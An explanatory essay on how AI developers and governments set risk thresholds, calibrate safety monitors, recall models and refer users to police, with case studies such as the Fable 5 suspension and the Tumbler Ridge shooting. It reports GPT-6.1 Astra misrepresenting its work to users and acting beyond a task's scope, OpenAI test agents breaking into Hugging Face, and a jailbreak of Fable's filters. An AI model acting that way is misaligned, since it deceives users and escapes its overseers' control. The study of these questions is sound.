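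Despite this case, Koessler and colleagues don't want companies to base release decisions mainly on risk thresholds yet. The probability of an AI catastrophe is extremely hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the necessary information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. Measuring a model's abilities is easier. The researchers therefore advise a company to choose a risk threshold first, then model how specific abilities could lead to harm, and set its capability thresholds where the estimated risk would pass the limit. The company should use the risk threshold only as a guide, because a bad estimate could otherwise put the capability threshold in the wrong place. If the estimate for a model exceeds the limit, the company could run more tests or notify its board.

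Companies have been slow to take this advice. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that developers still mostly use capability thresholds instead of limits on likelihood and severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 16% on setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI earned partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To score better, it would have to state how much risk of such harm it accepts, ideally as a probability.

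### Whom experts trust to choose

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds, since the harm falls largely on outsiders. A later survey that shares an author with their paper, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), found experts more doubtful about governments acting alone. Of the 379 experts invited, mostly from a network run by the OECD, 166 took part in autumn 2024. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

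| Who should set thresholds | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

Leaving the choice to companies alone was the least popular of the survey's 98 statements, but the leading developers set their capability thresholds this way. The experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44).

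Participants were much less sure about quantitative thresholds. Support was moderate (0.62), and about a third neither agreed nor disagreed. Most thought reliable ways of estimating risk were lacking (1.23). The average response was exactly zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a model.

These results are only suggestive. Fewer than 130 people answered the questions about who should decide, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

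### A false-alarm rate guaranteed in advance

An operator can also fix an error rate directly. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study a monitor that checks a model's output as it appears. A second model scores the safety of each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a cut-off. The operator chooses ε, the largest share of safe conversations that the monitor may interrupt.

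To set the cut-off, the operator runs the monitor on n conversations already labelled as safe and counts the number, k, that it wrongly flags. It then picks the most sensitive cut-off for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 999 safe conversations and an ε of 5%, the monitor may flag at most 49 of them. This guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5% on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure with different samples. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter version, in which the rate stays under the limit for all but a chosen small share of samples. This version usually needs more data and a less sensitive cut-off.

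Both guarantees hold only if the labelled conversations come from the same distribution as those the monitor will process in use. If an operator calibrates the monitor on general traffic and then sells it to biologists, the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also does not cover misses. In the tests on harmful conversations, false alarms stayed under control on both datasets. The best monitors caught nearly all the dangerous cases in one dataset, where the scoring model had been trained on similar material, but under 80% in the other.

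The same method can guarantee the miss rate instead, but this causes more false alarms and requires labelled dangerous conversations. By the formula, guaranteeing a miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 of them, and the monitor has to catch every one. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999. Few operators are likely to have that many real examples of someone trying to build a biological weapon, and invented examples may not resemble real ones.

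Schirmer and colleagues let the user of the method, in practice the company running the monitor, choose ε, the cap on the false alarm rate. One of their experiments tries values from 5% to 50%. As with any such cap, the number of false alarms per catch depends on the base rate. With ε at 5%, a monitor that catches 80% of dangerous conversations could raise 6,250 false alarms for each catch if ten conversations in a million are dangerous, and about six if one in 100 is.

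### The charge of false precision

The main objection to all these proposals is that people will have to invent many of the numbers, and others will then trust those numbers too much. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, for example, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the yearly harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage from each success. They start from $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year, an estimate with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

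Anterola and colleagues calculate that keeping the added harm from a model like Claude Mythos Preview under $1 billion a year would require access controls that cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. They set many of the inputs themselves and call the result "illustrative rather than precise". There is a danger that a regulator or journalist will repeat the 1.5% without that caveat. For biology, they found too little evidence to propose any number.

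Koessler and colleagues also warn that a company can exploit the uncertainty to steer an estimate towards the result it wants, "with an added veneer of plausibility". Stating acceptable risk in numbers has not produced agreement in older industries. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify.

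Supporters of stating the ratio reply that developers apply one even when they don't state it. Koessler and colleagues note that companies already make these judgements "implicitly" whenever they decide to develop or release a model. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the same logic in a test for language models. One question gives the cost of failing to act against a danger but omits the cost of acting needlessly. The right answer is to report a probability, point out the missing cost and make no decision. A developer with a finished model doesn't have that option, because holding the model back is also a decision.

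A threshold that doesn't state a success rate can still set the balance between false alarms and misses, but less visibly. Anterola and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no rule for their lowest cyber threshold, partly because they would have to defend any particular success rate. Under this rule, stronger safeguards apply once a model completes a full 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The authors want testers to fix the number of attempts in advance, but that number also affects the balance. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would trigger the rule in 40% of tests with ten attempts and in 92% of tests with fifty.

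This reply shows that a ratio is unavoidable, but an invented ratio may still be inaccurate. A company could also publish a ratio that played no part in its decision. It would be more honest to state a range in advance and check whether the decision changes within it, as the kidney study did with its seven cost ratios. In Kaur's example with a harm rate of 1 in 100, a regulator with an L of 100 needs 915 clean answers and one with an L of 10,000 needs 1,829. They don't have to agree on the ratio if there are 2,000 clean answers, which would satisfy both, or 520, which would satisfy neither. With 1,200, they would reach opposite decisions and would have to argue about how bad a miss is.

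## Stopping a model: recalls, withheld releases and off switches

A developer or government that stops a safe model takes it away from all its users at once, including the many who would never have asked it for anything dangerous. The harm from failing to stop a dangerous model may be permanent, because nobody can take back instructions for a weapon once someone has read them.

At launch, Claude Fable 5's filters interrupted under 5% of sessions. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch the model off for 19 days, interrupting every session. At the launch rate and with steady traffic, the filters would have taken more than a year to interrupt as many sessions as the shutdown did.

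### Why short stops need less evidence

The cost of a false alarm depends mainly on how long the stop lasts. In an invented example, each day without a safe model costs 1 unit, and a dangerous model left in service does 5,000 units of harm. Withdrawing a safe model for good costs 300 units, because a replacement arrives after 300 days. If stopping the model always prevents the harm, the decision rule gives these thresholds:

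| Action | Cost if the model is safe | Cost ratio R | Act if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day pause | 3 | 1,667 | 0.06% |
| 19-day suspension | 19 | 263 | 0.4% |
| Permanent withdrawal | 300 | 17 | 5.7% |

A miss causes the same loss in every row, but a false alarm causes less as the stop gets shorter. Evidence far too weak to justify withdrawing a model can therefore justify pausing it. At a 2% chance of danger, the expected loss is 100 units from leaving the model in service, 294 from withdrawing it and about 3 from pausing it.

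The threshold for a pause is this low because the example assumes that three days are enough to expose any danger. If investigators would recognize a dangerous model only half the time, the threshold doubles to 0.12%. If they had only a 1 in 100 chance, a pause would need as much evidence as a withdrawal, and a pause with no investigation would only delay the harm.

Short pauses can also add up. If a government paused this model for three days after every report with a 0.1% chance of being right, 999 in 1,000 pauses would be responses to false alarms. After 100 such pauses, users would have lost as many days of access as they would from a permanent withdrawal.

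An unannounced stop probably does the most harm on its first day, because businesses build models into their own software. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised clients to find every tool that might call the suspended models, and to check their promises to customers and their validation procedures before moving work to another model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't switch off their copies, so the last chance to stop an open model is before its release.

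### The order of 12 June

Three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive. The firm describes it as the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

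The order didn't cover Americans, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't reliably verify users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone. Even a nationality check at login wouldn't have been enough, because many people use Claude through other companies' software.

Nationality is also a poor guide to danger. The order's terms covered a Canadian accountant but not an American criminal. Who lost access depended on the tool officials used, which was designed to keep technology from foreign countries. Some notice might have allowed a narrower stop, since two weeks later the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations.

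The trigger was the Amazon researchers' report. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. At that point the company said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all of them already known. By 30 June it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts it more starkly, writing that the researchers obtained information about how to conduct a cyberattack. (The article discloses a connection to Amazon's board.)

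### Whether the order was a false alarm

The directive cited national security authorities, but Anthropic says it gave no details of the concern and that officials described their evidence to the company only verbally. The public therefore knows the government's reasons mostly from Anthropic, which disputes them.

There is still a reasonable case for the order. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable is the same model behind filters. Within days of the launch, officials learned that someone had got past those filters. They couldn't yet know how far the technique would extend, and leaving the model in service would give attackers time to find out. If a wave of cyberattacks would do far more harm than a few weeks without Fable, a small chance of danger was enough to justify the order, as in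 the 19-day row of the table.

Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding". It said one narrow jailbreak was not reason enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and warned that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers.

That objection is as much about the strength of the evidence as about the consequences of stopping a model. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Suppose testers would soon find a narrow jailbreak in every dangerous model and in 95% of acceptable ones. Finding one would then raise the odds that a model is dangerous by only about 5%, so a 1% chance would become about 1.05%. A universal jailbreak would be much stronger evidence, but no tester had found one in Fable.

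Anthropic had already said in its statement that day that it had found other public models could do the same. Officials could presumably have made that comparison before acting, or during a pause of a few days. If those models stay on sale, stopping Fable prevents little harm. But the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers tried, and a more determined attacker might have got further with the same technique. On the published evidence, a short pause seems defensible but 19 days seems hard to justify, unless officials knew something they haven't disclosed.

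Some observers doubt that danger was the real reason for the order. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company declined to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the model didn't seriously alarm officials and that they used the order to hurt an opponent. Nothing published settles the question, but motive would affect the threshold. An official who wanted to punish Anthropic wouldn't mind a false alarm, so almost any evidence would be enough.

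### The terms of return

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that negotiations had made "significant progress", and allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to the first organizations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that he also cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

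The clearest condition was the retrained classifier, which the same article describes as part of an agreement with the government. Anthropic published how often the classifier blocks the Amazon technique, but not the rate it was required to meet.

Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, so they could examine both before a broad release. It said it would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. The company described these promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so an outsider can't tell which, if any, the government had required.

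Another developer would learn little from this about how to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic acknowledged that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and its draft severity scale sets no score at which a government should stop a model.

### A licensing system in practice

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for government review of the most capable models. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's cybersecurity provisions as expanding voluntary oversight.

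Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner gives the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The argument starts with the government forcing Fable off the market. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced as "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. Conner argues that these steps amount to licensing together, though not individually, because every developer now knows what may happen to a company that refuses a request.

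The conclusion doesn't depend on Conner's politics. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also describes an involuntary preapproval system. Conner even concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The argument is convincing about the pressure on companies, but "licensing" may not be the right word, since a licence normally comes with published conditions and a way to appeal. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which may be a more accurate description. OpenAI also agreed to its delay, so we can't tell from this case what the government would have done if the company had refused.

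The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. In October, Conner still listed which models it covers as an open question. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy to enforce a request for information about the framework. Officials were still withholding the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

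Officials may keep the tests secret because publishing them could help developers prepare for them or help attackers find the gaps. Tech Policy Press suggests a compromise based on the export rules for hardware, which use public measures such as processor speed. Officials could keep their attack tests classified but publish a limit on computing power or capability. Developers would then know whether the government was reviewing them, but not what threshold it applied.

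### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* in the Wall Street Journal (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but it did poorly on alignment tests, which measure how closely a model follows what people want from it.

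OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor on deception and on "scope authorization", OpenAI's term for staying within the limits of a task. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It would also go ahead without asking permission, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

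OpenAI's stated standard was vague. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's verdict, but neither Ray nor Zeff reports a score or a cut-off. The most concrete part is the comparison with the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had published results showing that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

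GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have been worse than its predecessor and still better than a model OpenAI had already released. If Sol drew 100 flags and GPT-6 Astra drew 50, for example, a model that drew 70 would fall between them. Whether stopping such a model is a false alarm depends on the standard used, which could be the best model so far or an acceptable level of risk.

Taken literally, a rule against scoring worse than the previous model would also stop many models that are just as well aligned. If a new model is exactly as well aligned as the old one, chance alone will make it score lower on a given test about half the time, and on at least one of two independent tests about three-quarters of the time. OpenAI presumably allows some margin, but without the scores, outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

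A false alarm here would still have done much less harm than the one Anthropic alleged in June. Nobody had built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI's customers kept the model they had. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. If it was at least as capable, customers waited a few weeks for an improvement. OpenAI itself lost sales and some ground to its competitors, and it acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

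OpenAI also had unusual reasons to fear a miss that autumn. Zeff places the decision after a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue, and some of those systems were OpenAI's own. When a company expects to be blamed for the next incident, it weighs misses against false alarms more like the public does, though that may not last if the incidents stop.

### Stopping a model before release

A model withheld from the public can still do harm, because developers run models long before they sell them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week after it happened. OpenAI later deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role.

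OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved isolation, monitoring and its alignment thresholds. Smaller-scale work resumed first, under stricter controls. OpenAI held some larger training runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements. Restarting in stages reduces the time lost to a false alarm, because the work least likely to do harm resumes first.

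OpenAI can use *Control Room*, an off switch for research models, to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene. It took a week to notice the problem after the Hugging Face break-in, so faster detection would have mattered far more than a faster switch.

### Triggers written in advance

The people who stopped Fable and GPT-6.1 Astra used a good deal of judgement at the time. Others have tried to decide beforehand what should trigger a stop, which makes it harder for a company or a government to change its mind when stopping becomes inconvenient.

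Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risks below them. Formally, a test result determines whether a company must stop, but each company chooses the test, sets the threshold and judges the result, so in practice the decision is at its own discretion.

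California's SB 1047, a bill that the state legislature passed in August 2024, covered models mainly on the basis of two thresholds: more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training and a training cost above $100 million. Developers of these models would have had to build in a way to shut them down fully and write down the conditions under which they would do so. The bill left the decision to shut a model down to judgement rather than setting a numerical threshold for it. Developers also couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Because stopping a model can also do harm, they would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

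Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and in his veto message he objected to both kinds of error. He argued that small, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones but escape the rule (misses), and that large models would face strict standards even for basic functions (false alarms). A limit on computing power is easy to check but measures danger only indirectly.

OpenAI has since proposed a trigger for stopping training itself, in a paper published on the day the company confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. This resembles Anthropic's old rule-out standard, because the run stops unless the developer makes its case. Somebody has to judge whether the written argument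 is good enough. OpenAI describes a full safety case, of the kind other safety-critical industries use, as an aspiration.

The company then suggested common limits for all leading developers. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each limit before continuing. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could be used alongside other tests to tell when a model reaches a limit. That would make the trigger partly numerical, but the proposal doesn't set the exact level. OpenAI argues that limits should be shared because a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. If all developers stopped at the same point, a false alarm would do less harm to each of them.

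In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Officials would use both test results and their own discretion to decide when to block it. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, though someone would still have to decide when a model is "much stronger".

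A fixed wait applies to safe and dangerous models alike, so it produces a false alarm for every safe model, but it limits the harm from each false alarm. In the units of the earlier example, a wait of 60 to 90 days is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 1.2% to 1.8%, provided that testers find the danger in that time. Amodei opposes a general pause, which would not limit that harm.

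David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies use regulation to protect themselves from competition (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Amodei has an interest in the plan, because a large developer can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a small one. But the wait would hurt the developer with the strongest model most, and in November that was arguably Anthropic. An unpublished framework can also favour particular companies. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's through, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested.

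Conner proposes instead that Congress give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and possibly a congressional override. An official would still decide when to use the power, but a time limit would keep false alarms short. Officials could restrict a model for a few days on weak evidence, but would need stronger evidence to continue. On the day it lost Fable, Anthropic supported a similar government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

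Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct requires models to accept shutdown and puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). The decision to shut a model down is entirely a person's. The model isn't supposed to weigh whether the shutdown is a mistake, so it will accept false alarms as readily as justified stops.

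That makes sense when a person can restart an interrupted task, because a false alarm then does little harm, while a model that resisted shutdown could make a miss irreversible. It makes less sense when the model is doing something that is dangerous to leave half done, such as changing the settings of a power grid. When Microsoft published the draft, it hadn't yet used it in training, and it planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

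## When a chatbot company calls the police: the Tumbler Ridge case

Stopping a model affects everyone who uses it, while a referral to the police mostly affects one user and the people around them. But a needless referral may bring armed officers to the home of somebody who was only writing a story, and failing to make a needed one may leave a killer free to act.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a young person in Tumbler Ridge, a town of fewer than 2,500 people in British Columbia. The user had described scenarios of gun violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in the Lethbridge Herald (2026). OpenAI's staff reviewed the account, considered telling the police and banned the user instead. On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher's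 aide at the local secondary school before killing herself. The B.C. government (2026) counted 27 others wounded. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack.

### Four decisions about one account

OpenAI made four separate decisions about the account, each with its own threshold.

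| Stage | Who decides | Harm from a false alarm | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automated systems, at cut-offs OpenAI sets | Staff read a harmless person's conversations | Flagged |
| Review | Trained OpenAI staff | Investigators lose time on a harmless case | Considered for a ban and a referral |
| Ban | OpenAI staff, with a right of appeal | A harmless user loses the account | Banned |
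| Referral | OpenAI, though who within the company is in dispute | Police question or arrest a harmless person | Not referred |

OpenAI's April policy statement, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), describes the stages in more detail. Classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists flag suspicious activity. Reviewers then read the flagged messages with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, which OpenAI reserves for a small share of cases. The company doesn't give the cut-offs for its automated systems or the number of accounts they flag.

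The harm from a false alarm grows at each stage, so under the decision rule the threshold should rise too. Banning someone without calling the police can therefore be consistent. A reviewer might reasonably think a 1% chance of violence is enough to close an account but not enough to send police to someone's home.

A ban prevents little harm if the user can come back. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who open new accounts, but it missed her second account, which the company found only after her name became public. The ban had also ended the conversations that OpenAI's reviewers knew to watch, so a referral in June was probably their last good chance to prevent the attack.

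### What "credible and imminent" left out

On 26 February 2026 OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, writing that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

That standard has two parts, and a threat can meet only one of them. The attack came nearly eight months after the ban, so reviewers who decided in June that nothing was imminent may well have been right. If so, the miss was caused by the rule itself rather than by a mistake in applying it.

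Waiting for a threat to become imminent makes sense for someone who can keep watching. A therapist who sees a patient every week can call the police once vague talk turns into a plan. OpenAI gave up most of its ability to monitor the user when it banned them, but it kept a standard that depends on continued monitoring.

OpenAI gives no probability for these words in the letter or the April statement, so the weight given to a missed attack relative to a needless police visit depends on how reviewers interpret them. If reviewers refer a user only when an attack is at least 50% likely, they treat a missed attack as no worse than a needless visit. A 10% threshold treats it as 9 times as bad, and a 1% threshold as 99 times as bad. Almost everyone would consider a school shooting worse than 99 needless visits.

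But the ratio should include only the harm that a referral would prevent, and a referral might not have prevented this attack. The police had already dealt with the shooter several times and had detained her under the Mental Health Act more than once, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). One more report might have changed nothing, or it might have persuaded officers to look for guns in the house.

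Suppose an attack is 100,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and a referral months ahead would stop one attack in a hundred. Failing to refer a future attacker is then about 1,000 times as bad as referring someone harmless, so OpenAI should refer anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of carrying out an attack. Even with this pessimistic assumption about what the police can do, the threshold is far below what most people would take "credible and imminent" to mean.

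### The reasons for a high bar

OpenAI gave two reasons for not referring more people to the police. One, mentioned in O'Leary's letter, is the privacy of the "vast majority" of users, who use ChatGPT responsibly. The other, reported in Tumbler Ridge Lines' *Would open communication from Open AI have helped prevent this tragedy?*, is that officers turning up at the door can distress a young person and their family.

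That remark apparently comes from a statement to the Globe and Mail in February 2026. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026) attributes it to the newspaper and quotes one word from it, "distress", in connection with referring users too often. Edelson PC represents victims' families in suits against OpenAI, so it has an interest in making the reason sound weak.

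The strength of the argument about distress depends on how many homes OpenAI would have to send police to in order to prevent one attack. The distress of one visit does sound weak against eight deaths, and few people would object if it took 100 visits. But if it took a million, the distress would add up, and some visits would end very badly, since many of the people visited would be in a mental health crisis. OpenAI must have some idea of how many accounts looked as worrying as this one in June 2025, but neither the February letter nor the April statement includes that figure.

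The privacy argument has a similar gap. OpenAI's staff have already read the conversations before the company considers a referral, so part of the intrusion has already happened. But passing the conversations to the police is a much greater intrusion, because the police can search a home or make an arrest.

Edelson PC asks whether OpenAI's policies accounted for the risk of not reporting, or only for the risk of reporting too much. Edelson is an interested party, but the question is fair because the reasons OpenAI gave for its old threshold are all about false alarms.

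### What the lawsuits allege

Families of the victims filed seven suits against OpenAI in a California federal court in April 2026. Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school during the attack sued on 2 September, and the province of British Columbia and the local school board sued on 21 September. The province's suit was the 38th in that court over the shooting, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026).

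The September plaintiffs allege that an internal safety team recommended a referral and that OpenAI's leaders vetoed it. They claim that OpenAI put its reputation first and that the person responsible for the decision was Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whose work concerns policy and the company's public standing. According to Claims Journal (2026), Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him.

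Courts have tested very little of this so far.

| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account | OpenAI confirms it |
| Some employees wanted to alert the police | The Wall Street Journal reported it; OpenAI confirms that staff considered a referral |
| Leaders overruled the safety team | Alleged, untested |
| Lehane controlled the decision | Alleged, and OpenAI denies it |
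| Concern for the brand outweighed concern for lives | Alleged; Kwon says the people involved do prioritize safety |
| A referral would have prevented the attack | Untested |
| An AI company has a legal duty to warn the police | Untested, and OpenAI denies it |

EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) adds that one complaint alleges two rejected recommendations, not one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a defendant, has apologized to the town for failing to report the account, but that doesn't settle whether the law required a report.

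The dispute over Lehane bears on how OpenAI weighed false alarms against misses. Investigators who routinely handle violent threats and executives responsible for the company's image could agree from the same messages on the chance of an attack but disagree about a referral because they care about different harms. If the plaintiffs are right, the people best placed to judge the danger didn't decide how to weigh the two errors. It remains unclear who at OpenAI made the final decision if Kwon is right.

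The province wants OpenAI to pay for public services, including the emergency response, health care, and the demolition and replacement of the school. Its main claim relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist whose patient had talked of killing a woman and later did. The court held that therapists can have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. No court has yet extended that duty to an AI company. *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* (Lee, 2026) describes the province's theory as new and says it faces real obstacles.

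On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. In the chatbot's defence, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused over 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and had suggested professional help over 500 times. These figures also suggest that OpenAI's systems had a great deal of evidence about this user, although a model may refuse prompts for reasons unrelated to violence.

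Days earlier, a judge had declined to seal the shooter's conversations in full and allowed only narrow redactions. Outsiders may therefore be able to assess how strong the evidence was in June 2025, which is rarely possible with the thresholds that AI companies set.

The province also alleges that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats and then did it carelessly. This claim could have an unwelcome side effect, because a company that had never looked for threats, or never promised to act on them, would be harder to sue on this ground. A win for the province could make companies more careful about referrals or about what they promise.

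### How the criteria changed

OpenAI has described its standard for referrals in several ways.

| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Earlier OpenAI blog post, quoted by CP24 | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" |
| February 2026 letter, on the 2025 decision | "credible and imminent planning" |
| February 2026 letter, on the new criteria | "potential risk of imminent violence", even if the user doesn't discuss the target, means and timing |
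| April 2026 statement | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |

OpenAI's new wording is looser. It requires a "risk" rather than "planning", the harm no longer has to be "serious" or "physical", and a user can be referred without naming a victim, a weapon or a date. OpenAI also used to say it "may" refer such cases and now says it does.

OpenAI has kept the word "imminent" in every version of its referral standard. Yet O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the Tumbler Ridge account if it discovered the account today, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the shooter was about to act in June 2025. Either the conversations were more alarming than the company has acknowledged, or its reviewers now interpret "imminent" much more loosely. A user who read only the April statement might expect a higher threshold than the one OpenAI applies.

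In the letter, dated 16 days after the attack, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with mental health, behavioural and police experts "several months ago", so the company was apparently loosening its criteria before the shooting. If it had applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, it would by its own reckoning have referred this one. Rechecking old bans would have been sensible, because reviewers had already done most of the assessment. O'Leary's list of commitments doesn't include such a review.

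O'Leary promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated systems' cut-offs. The checks matter because reviewers never see an account that those systems fail to flag, however flexible the reviewers' criteria.

An outsider could almost estimate OpenAI's implied ratio from the change in criteria. The Tumbler Ridge account meets the new threshold but not the old one, so the change adds at least one catch. The estimate also requires the number of harmless accounts that meet only the new threshold, which is missing. Suppose the new criteria add 400 referrals a year. If they catch one extra attacker a year, that is 399 false alarms per extra catch, and if they catch one every ten years, it is 3,999.

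### Two hundred referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" between July and September, or a little more than two a day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If it had 500 million, OpenAI would have referred about one user in 2.5 million over the quarter.

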